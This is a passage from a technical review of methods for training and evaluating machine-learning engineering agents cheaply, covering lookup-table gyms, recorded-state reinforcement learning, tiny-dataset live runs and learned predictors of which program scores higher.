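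The margins look large partly because evaluation regret is scaled so that 1 corresponds to the worst score among the compared methods. If the best loss were 2.30 and the worst method reached 2.35, a regret of 0.25 would mean a difference of 0.0125, or about half a percent. In one pretraining example, the trained agent's choice beat the untrained model's by 0.67%. A gain of that size can still matter in an expensive run, but a fall in regret from 0.247 to 0.035 makes the improvement look much larger.

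The test set is also small, with five settings for pretraining and four for GRPO tuning. The published training configuration uses the test experiments as its validation set and scores the agent on them every five steps. If Guo and colleagues also used those scores to choose the final version of the agent, the results somewhat overstate its performance.

### Extrapolation or memory

Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned principles that carry over to larger experiments. It may instead have memorized which settings scored well in training, or picked up a shortcut that also happens to work in the test. Memorization is a serious possibility because the tables are small. The training portion of the GRPO-tuning table, for instance, has only 4 × 18 = 72 entries.

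Dataset names were excluded from the gym's descriptions so that the language model couldn't recall published results from its pretraining. This protection is incomplete, because the printed prompt for GRPO tuning names the dataset and the model, and the data-mixture prompt lists its datasets by name. Hiding names also doesn't stop the agent from using general knowledge, such as the rule that larger models need lower learning rates, or what it memorises from the tables during training.

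Another concern is that, in the repair step, a model that already has the answer can write a plausible argument that would not have led to it. Fine-tuning on repaired rollouts may therefore teach the agent to name the configurations that won in training and precede them with reasonable-sounding text. Every rollout in the distillation set ends at a best configuration, and the model is trained on each one eight times. Guo and colleagues did not report results for a version trained without the repaired rollouts, which would show how much those rollouts contribute.

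Changing the options prevents the agent from repeating a configuration it remembers, but it could still use a simple shortcut. In the published architecture example, the trained agent preferred a width of 512 in training and chose 640 in the test, each the middle of three values. Guo and colleagues call this a principle of balancing perplexity against computation. But always taking the middle width would have given the same answer, and the test prompt had already listed the best smaller designs, which also had the middle width. Making perplexity count ten times as much as computation would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that understood the trade-off would choose a wider network, while one that had learned the shortcut would still choose the middle width.

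The pretraining example is ambiguous in a similar way. For a model with 537M parameters and 20 billion tokens, the trained agent reasoned that the learning rate should lie between 0.00195, the best value for a 268M model, and 0.00069, the best for a 429M model, with a slight increase for the extra data. It then chose 0.00195. The reasoning is sensible, but the choice also exactly copies an earlier best setting. The trend it relied on is unreliable too. For the same amount of data, the formula Li and colleagues fitted lowers the learning rate by 28% between those two model sizes, whereas the listed values fall by 65%. Li and colleagues found that the loss is nearly flat around the optimum, so chance partly determines which grid point comes out best.

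Guo and colleagues' most demanding test used the GRPO-tuning task. They trained the agent only on experiments whose best configuration was the worst one in the test. Its regret rose, so it had carried over at least some of the settings that worked best in training. Regret fell quickly when they mixed in other experiments, and it reached about 0.02 with the normal training data. A meta-learning method called NAP had a regret of about 0.43 with the reversed data and 0.08 with the normal data, so the agent clearly copes better than NAP. The untrained model would have been a more useful comparison. If the agent did worse than the untrained model after misleading training, that would show it had learned which settings to pick rather than how to work them out.

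The best way to tell the explanations apart would be to alter the evidence in the trained agent's prompt. If its choices changed to match false results from the smaller experiments, it would be using the evidence, and if it did just as well without any results, it would be relying on memory. Guo and colleagues removed the results only for the untrained model. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this test with live experiments, in which agents tune the settings of 30 published research projects over five successive trials. Hiding the intermediate results lowered their scores, so the agents were making some use of the evidence.

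### Defaults, formulas and other cheap baselines

An agent can also look skilful because someone gave it a good starting point. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight small tabular datasets with five random seeds each. Their language-model tuner reached 88.7% cross-validation accuracy after one trial, while random search averaged 83.7% and two standard optimisers, TPE and GP-BO, about 86.5%. But the tuner's first trial was a fixed default configuration, a random forest with 100 trees, which the program evaluated before calling the language model. The starting accuracy was the same to within 0.01 percentage points across seven language models.

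The language model's own proposals added 0.40 points over the rest of a 12-trial budget but did not improve results on held-out test data. Rodrigues and colleagues then started random search from the same default. The language model led by 0.20 points after two trials, had lost its lead by the fifth, and was 0.37 points behind after twelve. On a vehicle-classification dataset, the language model stayed close to the default, while random search found a configuration that was 9 points better on test data.

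This doesn't refute the results on LLMConfig-Gym. Rodrigues and colleagues used language models without special training, their problems took little compute, and the language model held a small lead at two trials, which is within the range that Guo and colleagues care about. But the Rodrigues study provides a control that the gym's evaluation lacks. The trained agent starts with the best configurations from smaller experiments in its prompt. A fair comparison would let a classical method start from those configurations too and continue searching. Guo and colleagues tested reusing the configurations without further search, and only on the pretraining and GRPO-tuning tasks.

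Huai and colleagues gave every method the same starting configuration, and their results favour language models. On a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and the best classical method scored 0.018. However, they score the last of the five trials rather than the best, which puts random search at a disadvantage because its fifth guess is on average no better than its first.

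The pretraining task has an even cheaper competitor. Li and colleagues condensed their runs into a formula for the best learning rate $\eta$ and the best batch size $B$ in tokens, given a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}.$$

For the 537M model with 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.00155 and a batch of about 442,000 tokens, or 216 sequences. The agent chose 0.00195 and 128 sequences. When Li and colleagues tested the formula on a larger model, its settings came within 0.1% of the lowest loss found by an exhaustive search. The formula also needs no trials. Guo and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. The published version would have an unfair advantage, because Li and colleagues fitted it to runs from the same collection that supplies the test entries. Refitting it to the nine training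 settings would remove that advantage.

The choice of baseline also decides whether the agent saves money. Guo and colleagues estimate that its total cost would be 3.6 times lower than that of starting every search from scratch, once developers have used it on 30 large problems. Their analysis gives the number of problems $K$ at which training the agent begins to pay:

$$K > \frac{M E_m}{\Delta S\,\alpha}.$$

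Here $M$ is the number of small training problems, $E_m$ the number of runs on each, $\Delta S$ the number of large runs that the agent saves per problem, and $\alpha$ the ratio of the compute used by a large run to that used by a small one. With 9 training problems of 100 runs each, five large runs saved per problem and a compute ratio of 20, the agent saves as much compute as its training runs used after 900 / (5 × 20) = 9 problems. If a classical search with a good starting point needed only one more large run than the agent, it would take 45 problems.

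### Which experiments agents choose to buy

The agent in LLMConfig-Gym doesn't choose which small experiments to run, because the prompt supplies the best results from all of them. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make that choice. Each agent has to discover a scaling law, a formula that predicts the results of large training runs from small ones. It sees a catalogue of experiments with prices, which are usually based on the computation each run originally took. The agent buys results in batches, revises its formula, and decides when to stop. Its score depends on how well the formula predicts hidden results from larger runs.

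The benchmark by Meng and colleagues is a lookup table with prices. Every experiment in the catalogue has a stored result, so buying a result launches no training. Meng and colleagues call this method historical replay. The 30 tasks contain about 266,000 results that the agent can buy, including some from the runs by Li and colleagues. Each task also has a version in which the agent receives all the results at the start. Meng and colleagues used the benchmark to test existing agents and did not train any on it.

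When the eight agents were given all the results, they performed almost equally well, with median $R^2$ values between 0.723 and 0.753. When they had to buy the results, the medians fell and varied more, ranging from 0.235 to 0.570. The share of runs that did no better than predicting the average, or produced no score, rose from 11.4% to 31.7%. The 67 runs in which the agent bought the entire catalogue did about as well as the runs that received everything at the start, so the lower scores came from what the agents chose to buy.

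The agents mostly bought cheap experiments. Every agent typically began in the cheaper half of the price range and bought more expensive runs later. The agents' average spending ranged from 8% to 44% of the price of the full catalogue. Low spending wasn't always a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score while typically spending 4%, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol typically spent 35% and scored slightly lower.

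Results that take little compute can mislead an agent, as happened in one failed run. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict errors in image segmentation for 22 combinations of network and training method. It looked up eight results for each of four combinations that took little compute, to learn the shape of the curve. For 14 others, it looked up only two early results each and assumed that the same curve applied. The assumption was wrong, and those 14 combinations produced 96.4% of the squared error. Looking up a few larger runs for those combinations could have exposed the problem.

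Meng and colleagues also fitted one fixed formula to experiments chosen by simple rules. With a budget of 2% of the full price, choosing the cheapest experiments in every group gave a median $R^2$ of −1.456. Choosing experiments spread across each group's price range raised it to −0.005. Both results are poor, but the difference supports the idea that a trend is easier to find in experiments of widely different sizes. The agent in LLMConfig-Gym gets no practice in making this choice, because its trials have no prices and each counts the same.

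### What the table omits

Like the NAS-Bench searchers, an agent trained on LLMConfig-Gym writes no code and can change only the settings included in the table. In the pretraining runs, for instance, the learning rate always falls to the same very low value by the end of training. Li and colleagues found that the best peak rate is lower under another common schedule, which ends at a tenth of the peak rate. The agent learns the best peak rate for one schedule and can't discover that it depends on the schedule.

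The agent also never faces a crash. In a live run, a malformed setting would usually produce an error message, but the gym returns the score of a similar valid configuration. Missing libraries, out-of-memory errors on the GPU and corrupted data files can't occur. Many of these problems can still arise in the 30 projects that Huai and colleagues assembled, because their agents work with the original scripts and logs and every trial is a live run. But those runs use about a tenth of the original training budget, and the agents can change only listed settings.

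LLMConfig-Gym also ignores how long experiments take and counts only trials. NAS-Bench-101 returned a training time that a searcher could add up, and *SLDBench v2* counts most experiments by the computation they used. A developer whose runs each take a week and wait in a queue for GPUs would often start several at once, and would need to choose experiments that are informative together. LLMConfig-Gym gives its agent no practice at this, because the agent runs its five trials in sequence and always sees one result before choosing the next configuration.

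## Recorded states and very small live runs: ML-Agent and SandMLE

A lookup table covers only a fixed set of options, and an agent that writes its own code goes outside that set with its first edit. A replayed log can hold whole programs, but only those that earlier agents wrote, and an agent in training soon writes programs that are not in the log.

### A one-line change

Suppose a log contains a program that trains an image classifier to 91.6% accuracy. The agent in training starts from this program and changes one line. It might rename a variable, which has no effect. Or it might turn off shuffling, so that the program no longer mixes the training images into random order. If the files are sorted by class, the network then sees thousands of cats in a row, followed by thousands of dogs, and its accuracy collapses. The environment has four ways to respond (the numbers are invented):

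| Response | Variable renamed | Shuffling turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | No result | No result |
| Return the nearest record | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Predict the result | 91.5% | 88.0% |
| Run the program live | 91.6% | 24.0% |

Refusing to return results for unrecorded actions never misleads the agent, but it would end most rollouts early. If each action has an 80% chance of matching a recorded one, a rollout of ten actions has only an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of matching throughout. An agent that gets results only for recorded actions also does little more than imitate the agents that produced them.

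Returning the nearest record fails for a different reason. The two edited programs are about equally close to the original, so the agent gets 91.6% for both. It would get the same score for almost any small edit, including one that breaks the program, so it would have no reason to prefer a good edit to a bad one. A prediction may be closer to the true score, but the log can't be used to correct it when it is wrong. A live run is reliable but requires the computation that the log was supposed to avoid.

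Developers can also split the work, taking everything up to the change from the log and running only the change.

### ML-Agent: a recorded history and one new action

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this split to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first made the log by having an agent driven by GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, produce 10,000 trajectories, each limited to 15 steps and 30 minutes. At each step the agent could look at files, have a second model edit a script, run a script or submit an answer. To vary the trajectories, they collected at least 100 ideas for improving a program, kept the ten that differed most from the rest, and told the agent to begin each trajectory with one to three of them.

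The trajectories cover nine tasks, chosen partly because they run quickly. Four use images: CIFAR-10 objects, cats and dogs, diseased leaves, and cacti in aerial photographs. Three use tabular data to predict house prices, the fate of passengers on a fictional spaceship, and the properties of transparent conductors. The other two involve grading essays by English learners and using a citation network to sort research papers by subject.

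The model first learned to imitate the trajectories. Liu and colleagues then drew 10,000 *states* from them for reinforcement learning, where a state is everything in the agent's context at one moment. The model reads a recorded state and writes one action, the environment carries it out, and the rollout ends.

| Part of the rollout | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Task description | Recorded trajectory |
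| Earlier actions, outputs and errors | Recorded trajectory |
| The next action | The model in training |
| The result of that action | Live execution |
| Any later action | Does not occur |

ML-Agent therefore never looks up the result of a new experiment. It saves the time needed to reach the point where the experiment begins. An edit can run only on the files as they stood at that step, so a transcript is not enough. Developers have to save a copy of the workspace for each state or rebuild it from the recorded edits.

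The reward for an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$R(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{invalid action or error}\\ 0 & \text{valid action that is not an edit, or a resource failure}\\ \dfrac{m_{t+1}-m_t}{m_{\text{best}}-m_{\text{init}}} & \text{edit that runs successfully,}\end{cases}$$

where $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the action, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the score of the starting script and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. If the starting script has 70% accuracy and the best human solution has 90%, an edit that raises accuracy from 78% to 82% earns 4/20 = 0.20. Running out of memory earns 0, the same as reading a file and more than an edit that lowers the score.

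### Why one step is easier to learn

Training on whole trajectories maximises

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{s} d^{\pi_\theta}(s)\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with weights $\theta$ and $d^{\pi_\theta}(s)$ measures how often that agent reaches state $s$. Estimating $d^{\pi_\theta}$ is the expensive part, because after each update developers have to let the agent work through the tasks again. Liu and colleagues replace it with $d^{\pi_e}$, the fixed distribution of states in the recorded trajectories. They argue that an untrained agent handles the environment's format too poorly to reach useful states, and that once an agent can handle it, the states it reaches change little from one update to the next.

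The replacement also removes part of what the agent could learn. In the original objective, $\theta$ affects both the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes in them, so an action can be worth taking because it leads to a better state. With $d^{\pi_e}$ fixed, only the immediate reward counts.

Suppose the agent replaces a small network with a larger one, and accuracy falls from 78% to 76% because the learning rate is now too high. Lowering the learning rate brings accuracy to 84%. With the 20-point range above, the two edits receive rewards of −0.10 and +0.40. Training on the whole trajectory can credit the larger network with the later gain. Training on single steps discourages the switch to the larger network. It also lets the agent practise the second edit only if some recorded trajectory already includes the first.

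The agent also practises recovering from GPT-4o-mini's bugs and abandoned plans rather than its own, which may be different. Training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini's trajectories first reduces this mismatch, since the agent then tends to reach similar states. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and started from the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning raised scores by about 13% on tasks used in training but lowered them by about 12% on new ones.

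### Results on new tasks

In the tests, the agent completes whole trajectories, so it does have to work from the results of its own earlier choices. Liu and colleagues measured the average improvement over each task's starting script on three of the training tasks and ten new tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions. Across all 13, ML-Agent improved the score by an average of 16.4%. The untrained 7B model improved it by 1.4% in the same kind of agent program, and the best result with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, was 13.1%. GPT-5 reached 21.0% in the tree-search program AIDE.

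The average gain on the ten new tasks was 15.9%, but most of it came from two tasks, identifying whales (72.9%) and cleaning up scanned documents (52.4%). The other eight averaged 4.2%. Training on a wider range of tasks seems to help, since training on three, six and nine tasks gave gains on new tasks of roughly 3%, 6% and 16%.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same imitation-trained model on whole trajectories, with a live run for every experiment.

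| Reinforcement learning on | Three training tasks | Ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps from recorded states | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Whole live trajectories | 10.7% | 2.9% |

Single-step training did better and used less GPU time. But both versions had only 39 updates, and learning from whole trajectories is slower because it is harder to determine which of many actions earned the reward. The comparison is good evidence that recorded states help when there is little compute, though training on whole trajectories might do as well with more updates.

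Collecting the recorded trajectories cost more than both training stages combined. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $214 for the trajectories, $79 for the imitation stage and $29 for reinforcement learning, and the $214 covers only fees for GPT-4o-mini. At up to 30 minutes each, 10,000 trajectories could take as much as 5,000 hours of machine time. Developers can spread the expense by reusing the states, but as the agent improves, a fixed pool becomes less and less like the states the agent would reach itself. Refreshing the pool with the agent's own trajectories would require more live runs.

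### Rebuilding the workspace from a log

Logs can also be used to rebuild workspaces for new experiments. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with public records of command-line agents, mostly working on data processing, system administration and security. Its program goes through the file operations in a trajectory in order. If the agent read a file and later edited it, the program restores the version from before the edit. It leaves out files the agent created, because they may contain the solution.

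This recovers only the files the agent opened, an average of 2.9 per workspace. A language model, instructed not to solve the task, then adds the missing code, data and settings, raising the average to 22.4 files. Another prompted model judges whether the workspace contains enough to attempt the task. It accepted 40.2% of the command-line workspaces before the additions and 93.5% after them. These figures measure whether the context looks sufficient, and a workspace could be accepted even if its project did not build.

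In a rebuilt workspace, an agent can change any line and run the result, which removes the coverage gap, but every run is live and so still requires the full computing. Wu and colleagues used the workspaces to produce better examples for imitation and did no reinforcement learning, though the same workspaces could support it. They had a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve the recorded tasks again, and trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new solutions. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 47.0% to 52.1%, whereas training on the original trajectories lowered it to 36.7%. Part of the difference between these two results comes from the stronger teacher. Another comparison kept the same teacher and varied only the workspaces. In one of the two test programs, the score was 48.7% with restored files alone and 52.9% with the added files as well.

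The invented files are a serious weakness for machine-learning experiments. A transcript may show only the first few rows of a dataset, and a model that makes up the rest can't reproduce the patterns that determined the original scores. The new program would run, but its accuracy would be a poor guide to performance on the original problem. Developers could avoid this for Kaggle tasks by downloading the real data, but the training runs would then be long again.

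### SandMLE: a live run on a tiny dataset

Zhou and colleagues reduce the running time directly. Their system, SandMLE, runs every program the agent writes, but on only 50 to 200 samples. They created new tasks instead of shrinking existing Kaggle datasets, because they needed more tasks and because a smaller test set would make the human leaderboard scores meaningless. Four prompted language models, working in sequence, build the new tasks from 60 MLE-bench seed tasks.

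The first model designs the task. For example, it took a competition to identify animals in wildlife photographs, kept the basic structure of 23 classes of very unequal size, and changed the subject to road damage photographed from a moving vehicle. It also specified a rule connecting measurable features to the labels, and some noise to make the problem harder.

The second model writes a program that generates the data. In the road task, the program draws 147 artificial images of road surfaces with cracks and potholes, and blurs them more in later frames to imitate motion. It assigns labels using features such as contrast and edge density. It also trains several simple solutions, whose scores help set thresholds for bronze, silver and gold medals. The third model writes the grading program, and the fourth writes the task description. Zhou and colleagues discard a task if its programs keep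 failing, its thresholds are out of order, or random predictions beat the gold threshold. From 1,200 designs they kept 912 tasks, 848 for training and 64 for validation.

Average execution time fell from 196.2 seconds on the seed tasks to 14.3 seconds on the new ones. In training, Zhou and colleagues sample four rollouts of up to 20 turns for each task. If all 80 turns run a program that takes the average time, each update requires 19 minutes of execution for a new task, compared with 4.4 hours for a seed task.

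The reward gives partial credit: up to 0.1 for correct format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for passing the median threshold, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for reaching bronze, silver and gold. A correctly formatted submission at bronze level therefore earns 0.7. Partial credit matters a great deal for small models, which almost never reach gold by chance. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only format and gold, the 30-billion-parameter model won half as many medals.

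### Does the practice carry over to full-size data?

Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models on 22 real MLE-bench competitions with full datasets. The table shows how many competitions each model won a medal in when run with the simple agent program from training. For comparison, they trained models to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solutions to the 60 seed tasks.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | SandMLE |
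|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

SandMLE reports relative gains of 20% to 67% over imitation training, which amount to medals in one or two more competitions. All three models improved, but a single lucky result would substantially change the measured gain for any one of them. When run within AIDE, the 14B model went from six medals to seven and the 30B model stayed at three.

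MLE-Dojo is a broader test that adds 62 Kaggle tasks and bases its score on the share of human entries that the agent beats. With the benchmark's own agent program, the 30B model's score rose from 29.1 to 38.6, and its share of valid submissions rose from 71.0% to 83.9%. If invalid submissions count as zero, the average score of valid submissions rose from about 41 to 46, so more than half of the overall gain came from failing less often. The gains were smaller in AIDE, which already repairs broken programs. There, the 30B model's score rose from 26.0 to 28.7 and the 14B model's from 37.7 to 37.9.

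Agents can learn from tiny datasets how to write programs that run, and these results suggest that this skill transfers well. It is harder to tell how much the agents learned about choosing methods. Zhou and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on the full-size tasks, a step their approach is designed to avoid.

### What 150 samples can't teach

The best method often depends on the amount of data. With 100 training images, a simple classifier on a few well-chosen features may beat a large network, which would memorise the examples. With 100,000 images, the large network usually wins. An agent trained only at the smaller size could learn a preference for simple classifiers that is wrong in most real competitions. The artificial labels may strengthen this preference, since a program that finds the hidden rule about edges and contrast can do better than it would on real photographs.

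Scores on such small datasets are also noisy. If 50 of the 147 road images are used for testing, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/50}$). Repeating the experiment doesn't average out this error, because every rollout uses the same test images. An agent might win a medal with a method that wouldn't earn one on a larger test set.

Memory is rarely a problem either. The 147 images are 1024 × 768 pixels each and take up about 350 megabytes uncompressed. One of the seed tasks has 196,157 samples, and that many images of the same size would fill 463 gigabytes, so a program would have to load them in batches. An agent that practises only on the small set can load everything at once and never find out that this fails on a much larger one.

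SandMLE includes no long training runs, because it stops any program after 90 seconds during training. The final tests allow four hours, 160 times as long. SandMLE excludes rollouts that exceed the limit from the update, so the agent is neither punished nor rewarded for trying something slow. It also gets no practice at saving intermediate results or abandoning a long run that is going badly.

### Running time as part of the lesson

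Live runs favour fast programs when workers send in results as they finish, and Yang and colleagues worked out by how much. If the agent chooses program $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and it takes time $\Delta t_x$, a training period of length $T$ yields about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

results for it. The program's total influence on the update is proportional to $n_x$ times its advantage $A_x$, which measures how much better than expected it scored.

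Suppose a one-minute program has an advantage of 0.2 and a ten-minute program an advantage of 1.0, and the agent chooses each half the time. In 100 minutes, the fast program returns 50 results and the slow one 5. Their influences are 50 × 0.2 = 10 and 5 × 1.0 = 5, so training favours the fast program even though the slow one's advantage is five times as large. The *duration-aware* correction multiplies each result by its running time. The influences become 50 × 1 × 0.2 = 10 and 5 × 10 × 1.0 = 50, which restores the ratio of 1 to 5. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide the times by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

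On the text-classification task where the uncorrected agent had settled on logistic regression, the corrected agent found slower but better programs, such as ones using gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. The average running time of its programs still fell during training. Timeouts may be one reason, because the correction can't recover the score of a program that the environment stopped before it finished.

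An instant substitute removes this bias but hides the running times that the agent will face later. Suppose one program reaches 91.6% in a minute and another reaches 91.8% in ten hours. An agent that gets both results instantly will learn to choose the second. In a 24-hour competition, it could then finish only two experiments and would have little chance to improve through repeated trials. To account for running time, the substitute could estimate how long each program would take and subtract that from a simulated time budget, as searches on NAS-Bench-101 do with recorded times.

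### Faraday: learning to shrink an experiment

Another way to keep live runs short is to give the agent a small compute budget and let it decide what to cut. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) trains Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs a larger coding model. In each task, Faraday has 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200 GPU to reproduce a figure that has been removed from a research paper. Each training update uses eight rollouts of each of ten tasks, so the agent's experiments take at most 80/7, or about 11.4, H200-hours per update.

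Many of the original experiments are far too large for this budget, so Faraday is told to run the most faithful smaller version. A prompted language model then grades the result on the experiment's design, use of compute and scientific integrity, and on the figure and the claim it supports. Faraday therefore practises deciding how to shrink an experiment without losing the effect it is meant to show, a decision that is already made in SandMLE. Falck and colleagues chose small budgets partly to get enough rollouts, and partly because they consider running quick, minimal experiments a skill that carries over to larger ones.

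Falck and colleagues tested this on eight figures that they expected to need less than eight hours on eight B300 GPUs. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on five of the eight and on average. The grader was the same kind that had supplied Faraday's reward, and they had not checked its grading on experiments of that size.

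## Predicting which of two programs will score higher: ForeAgent and ForeCritic

SandMLE and Faraday keep live runs short. An agent can also save GPU time by running fewer programs, if it can tell in advance which ones are worth running. If it has written two programs but can run only one, it just needs to predict which would score higher, not everything each program would do.

### A corpus of program pairs

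Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the Predict-before-Execute corpus with *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* to test this kind of prediction. It contains programs that AIDE and a similar search agent, AutoMind, wrote for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They started with 1,329 programs that ran successfully, then removed duplicates and limited how many could use the same popular method, which left 895. They paired programs for the same task and discarded pairs without a clear winner, which left 18,438 pairs. Each pair is labeled with the program that scored higher on the hidden test data in a live run. The largest tasks have 50 programs and about 1,225 pairs, and the smallest have three of each.

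This selection leaves out programs that crash and most near-ties. An agent in training produces plenty of both.

### What the language model reads

The code alone doesn't show whether a dataset has 500 rows or 5 million, and which program scores higher often depends on that. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the predictor a *data report* along with the task description and the two programs. To make the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that measures properties of the data without training a model. A human expert checks the script's output for errors, and GPT-5.1 then interprets the results in words. If 8.5% of the labels are positive, for instance, the report states that the classes are very unequal and that accuracy would be a misleading metric.

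The predictor writes brief reasoning, names the program it expects to win and gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Its prompt includes an instruction not to prefer a program merely for being more complex. In one pair, one program used a deep neural network to rate questions and answers, and the other used LightGBM, a method that combines decision trees. The report showed only about 5,500 samples. The predictor concluded that the network would probably overfit and correctly chose LightGBM, while human judges had favoured the network.

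DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, picked the higher-scoring program in 61.5% of all pairs when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 reached 58.8%, and a rule that always chose the more complex program reached 50.8%. In a separate comparison, Zheng and colleagues varied the input given to DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task description and code | 56.7% |
| The same, with data context from the wrong task | 56.8% |
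| The same, with the script's numerical output | 59.0% |
| The same, with the written report | 61.3% |

Irrelevant context added almost nothing, so the report helps because it describes the right data. Reasoning mattered more than model size. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek's accuracy with the report fell from 61.3% to 55.9% when it answered without reasoning first. In the Qwen family, accuracy levelled off beyond 30 billion parameters.

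Search agents usually score a program on part of the training data that they have set aside. Running both programs and comparing their scores on this validation data identified the one that scored higher on the test data in only 72.2% of pairs, so DeepSeek achieved about half of the improvement over guessing that an agent gets from running both.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek picked the higher-scoring program in 76.4% of pairs when the task was matching patent phrases, but in only 38.7% when it was predicting types of forest cover, which is worse than guessing. It was weak at ranking longer lists. Given five programs, it identified the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.22 with the actual rankings.

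A predictor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek's accuracy rose with its stated confidence. This makes it possible to use a *confidence gate*, which accepts a prediction when confidence is high and triggers a live run otherwise.

### ForeAgent: predict, then verify

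Zheng and colleagues built the predictor into AIDE and called the result ForeAgent. AIDE writes and runs one improvement at a time, whereas ForeAgent writes ten candidates, has DeepSeek compare them in pairs, and runs only the winner. The predictor's choice counts only if its confidence is at least 0.7, but ForeAgent runs one program per round even when the comparisons are uncertain. ForeAgent then adds the winner's measured score to the search tree, so a wrong prediction can waste a run but can't add a false score.

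Zheng and colleagues tested ForeAgent on five scientific tasks, with three runs per task and a 12-hour limit. It reached its peak performance in a sixth of the time and explored 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE. The share of human competitors it beat rose from 69.5% to 73.9% on average. They report this increase of 4.4 percentage points as a 6% gain, which is the relative improvement.

About four-fifths of the gain came from one task, identifying cacti in aerial photographs, where the share of competitors beaten rose from 69.8% to 87.7%. The average gain on the other four tasks was about one percentage point. Two of these left almost no room for improvement because AIDE already beat over 99% of competitors.

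The predictor may also correct for misleading validation scores. When AIDE changed a program to improve it, the test score improved 30% of the time, compared with 53% for ForeAgent. However, running the best two candidates in each round instead of one lowered the average share of competitors beaten to 64.2%, below AIDE's result. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in the additional validation scores, but results varied so much that chance could also explain it.

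### ForeCritic: learning only the winner

DeepSeek had no special training for these comparisons. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a dedicated predictor, ForeCritic, on pairs from the same corpus. They call it a *world reward model*, meaning that it learns from the results of real runs to predict which candidate will win, without first predicting what would happen during the run.

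ForeCritic has 9 billion parameters. It starts from Kev-9B, an open model built to choose between listed options. It reads the task, the data report and both programs, and assigns each program a probability of winning, without generating any text. Training on one pair minimises

$$-\log w_Y,$$

where $w_Y$ is the probability that the model gave to the program that won. A probability of 0.9 for the winner gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Training on 5,000 pairs took about 33 GPU-hours, not counting the live runs that had produced the labels.

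ForeCritic picked the higher-scoring program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs. Many of these programs had already appeared in training, paired with different programs. The accuracies in the first two rows below are calculated by subtraction from those Lee and colleagues published.

| Programs in the pair | Pairs | Kev-9B | ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 6,442 | 54.9% | 81.5% |
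| One seen in training | 5,495 | 54.6% | 77.7% |
| Neither seen in training | 501 | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| All | 12,438 | 54.5% | 79.4% |

ForeCritic has an advantage when it has seen a program in training. If it learns that program A beats B and that B beats C, it can infer that A beats C without understanding any of them. The 5,000 training pairs have 10,000 slots, filled by at most 895 different programs, so each program that appears does so at least 11 times on average. This gives the model many chances to learn which programs score well.

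The 71.5% is the better estimate for an agent that writes new programs. Lee and colleagues argue that the 501 pairs of new programs are simply harder, because Kev-9B also did worse on them. Kev-9B's lower score is weak evidence for this, because Kev-9B is close to guessing on every group of pairs, and guessing gets about 50% right however hard the pairs are.

That figure applies only to familiar tasks, because all 26 tasks occur in training. ForeCritic could have learned that a certain family of networks scores well on a certain dataset, which would help it judge new programs for that dataset but not for another. Lee and colleagues also tested it on 91 pairs of programs from ten MLE-Dojo tasks, only one of which was in the training data. ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of its judgments and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without reasoning, in 63.7%. This suggests that much of the skill carries over to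 new tasks, but with so few pairs the difference between the models could be due to chance.

ForeCritic's probabilities are well calibrated on the corpus. When it gave one program a probability of at least 0.9, which happened in 38% of pairs, it was right 95.2% of the time. Given its overall accuracy, it was right about 70% of the time on the other 62%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 kept 72% of pairs, with 86.8% accuracy. On the MLE-Dojo programs, the 0.7 threshold kept only half of the judgments, with 80.0% accuracy, so developers would need to recheck a threshold on new tasks.

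### Why a predicted log adds no evidence

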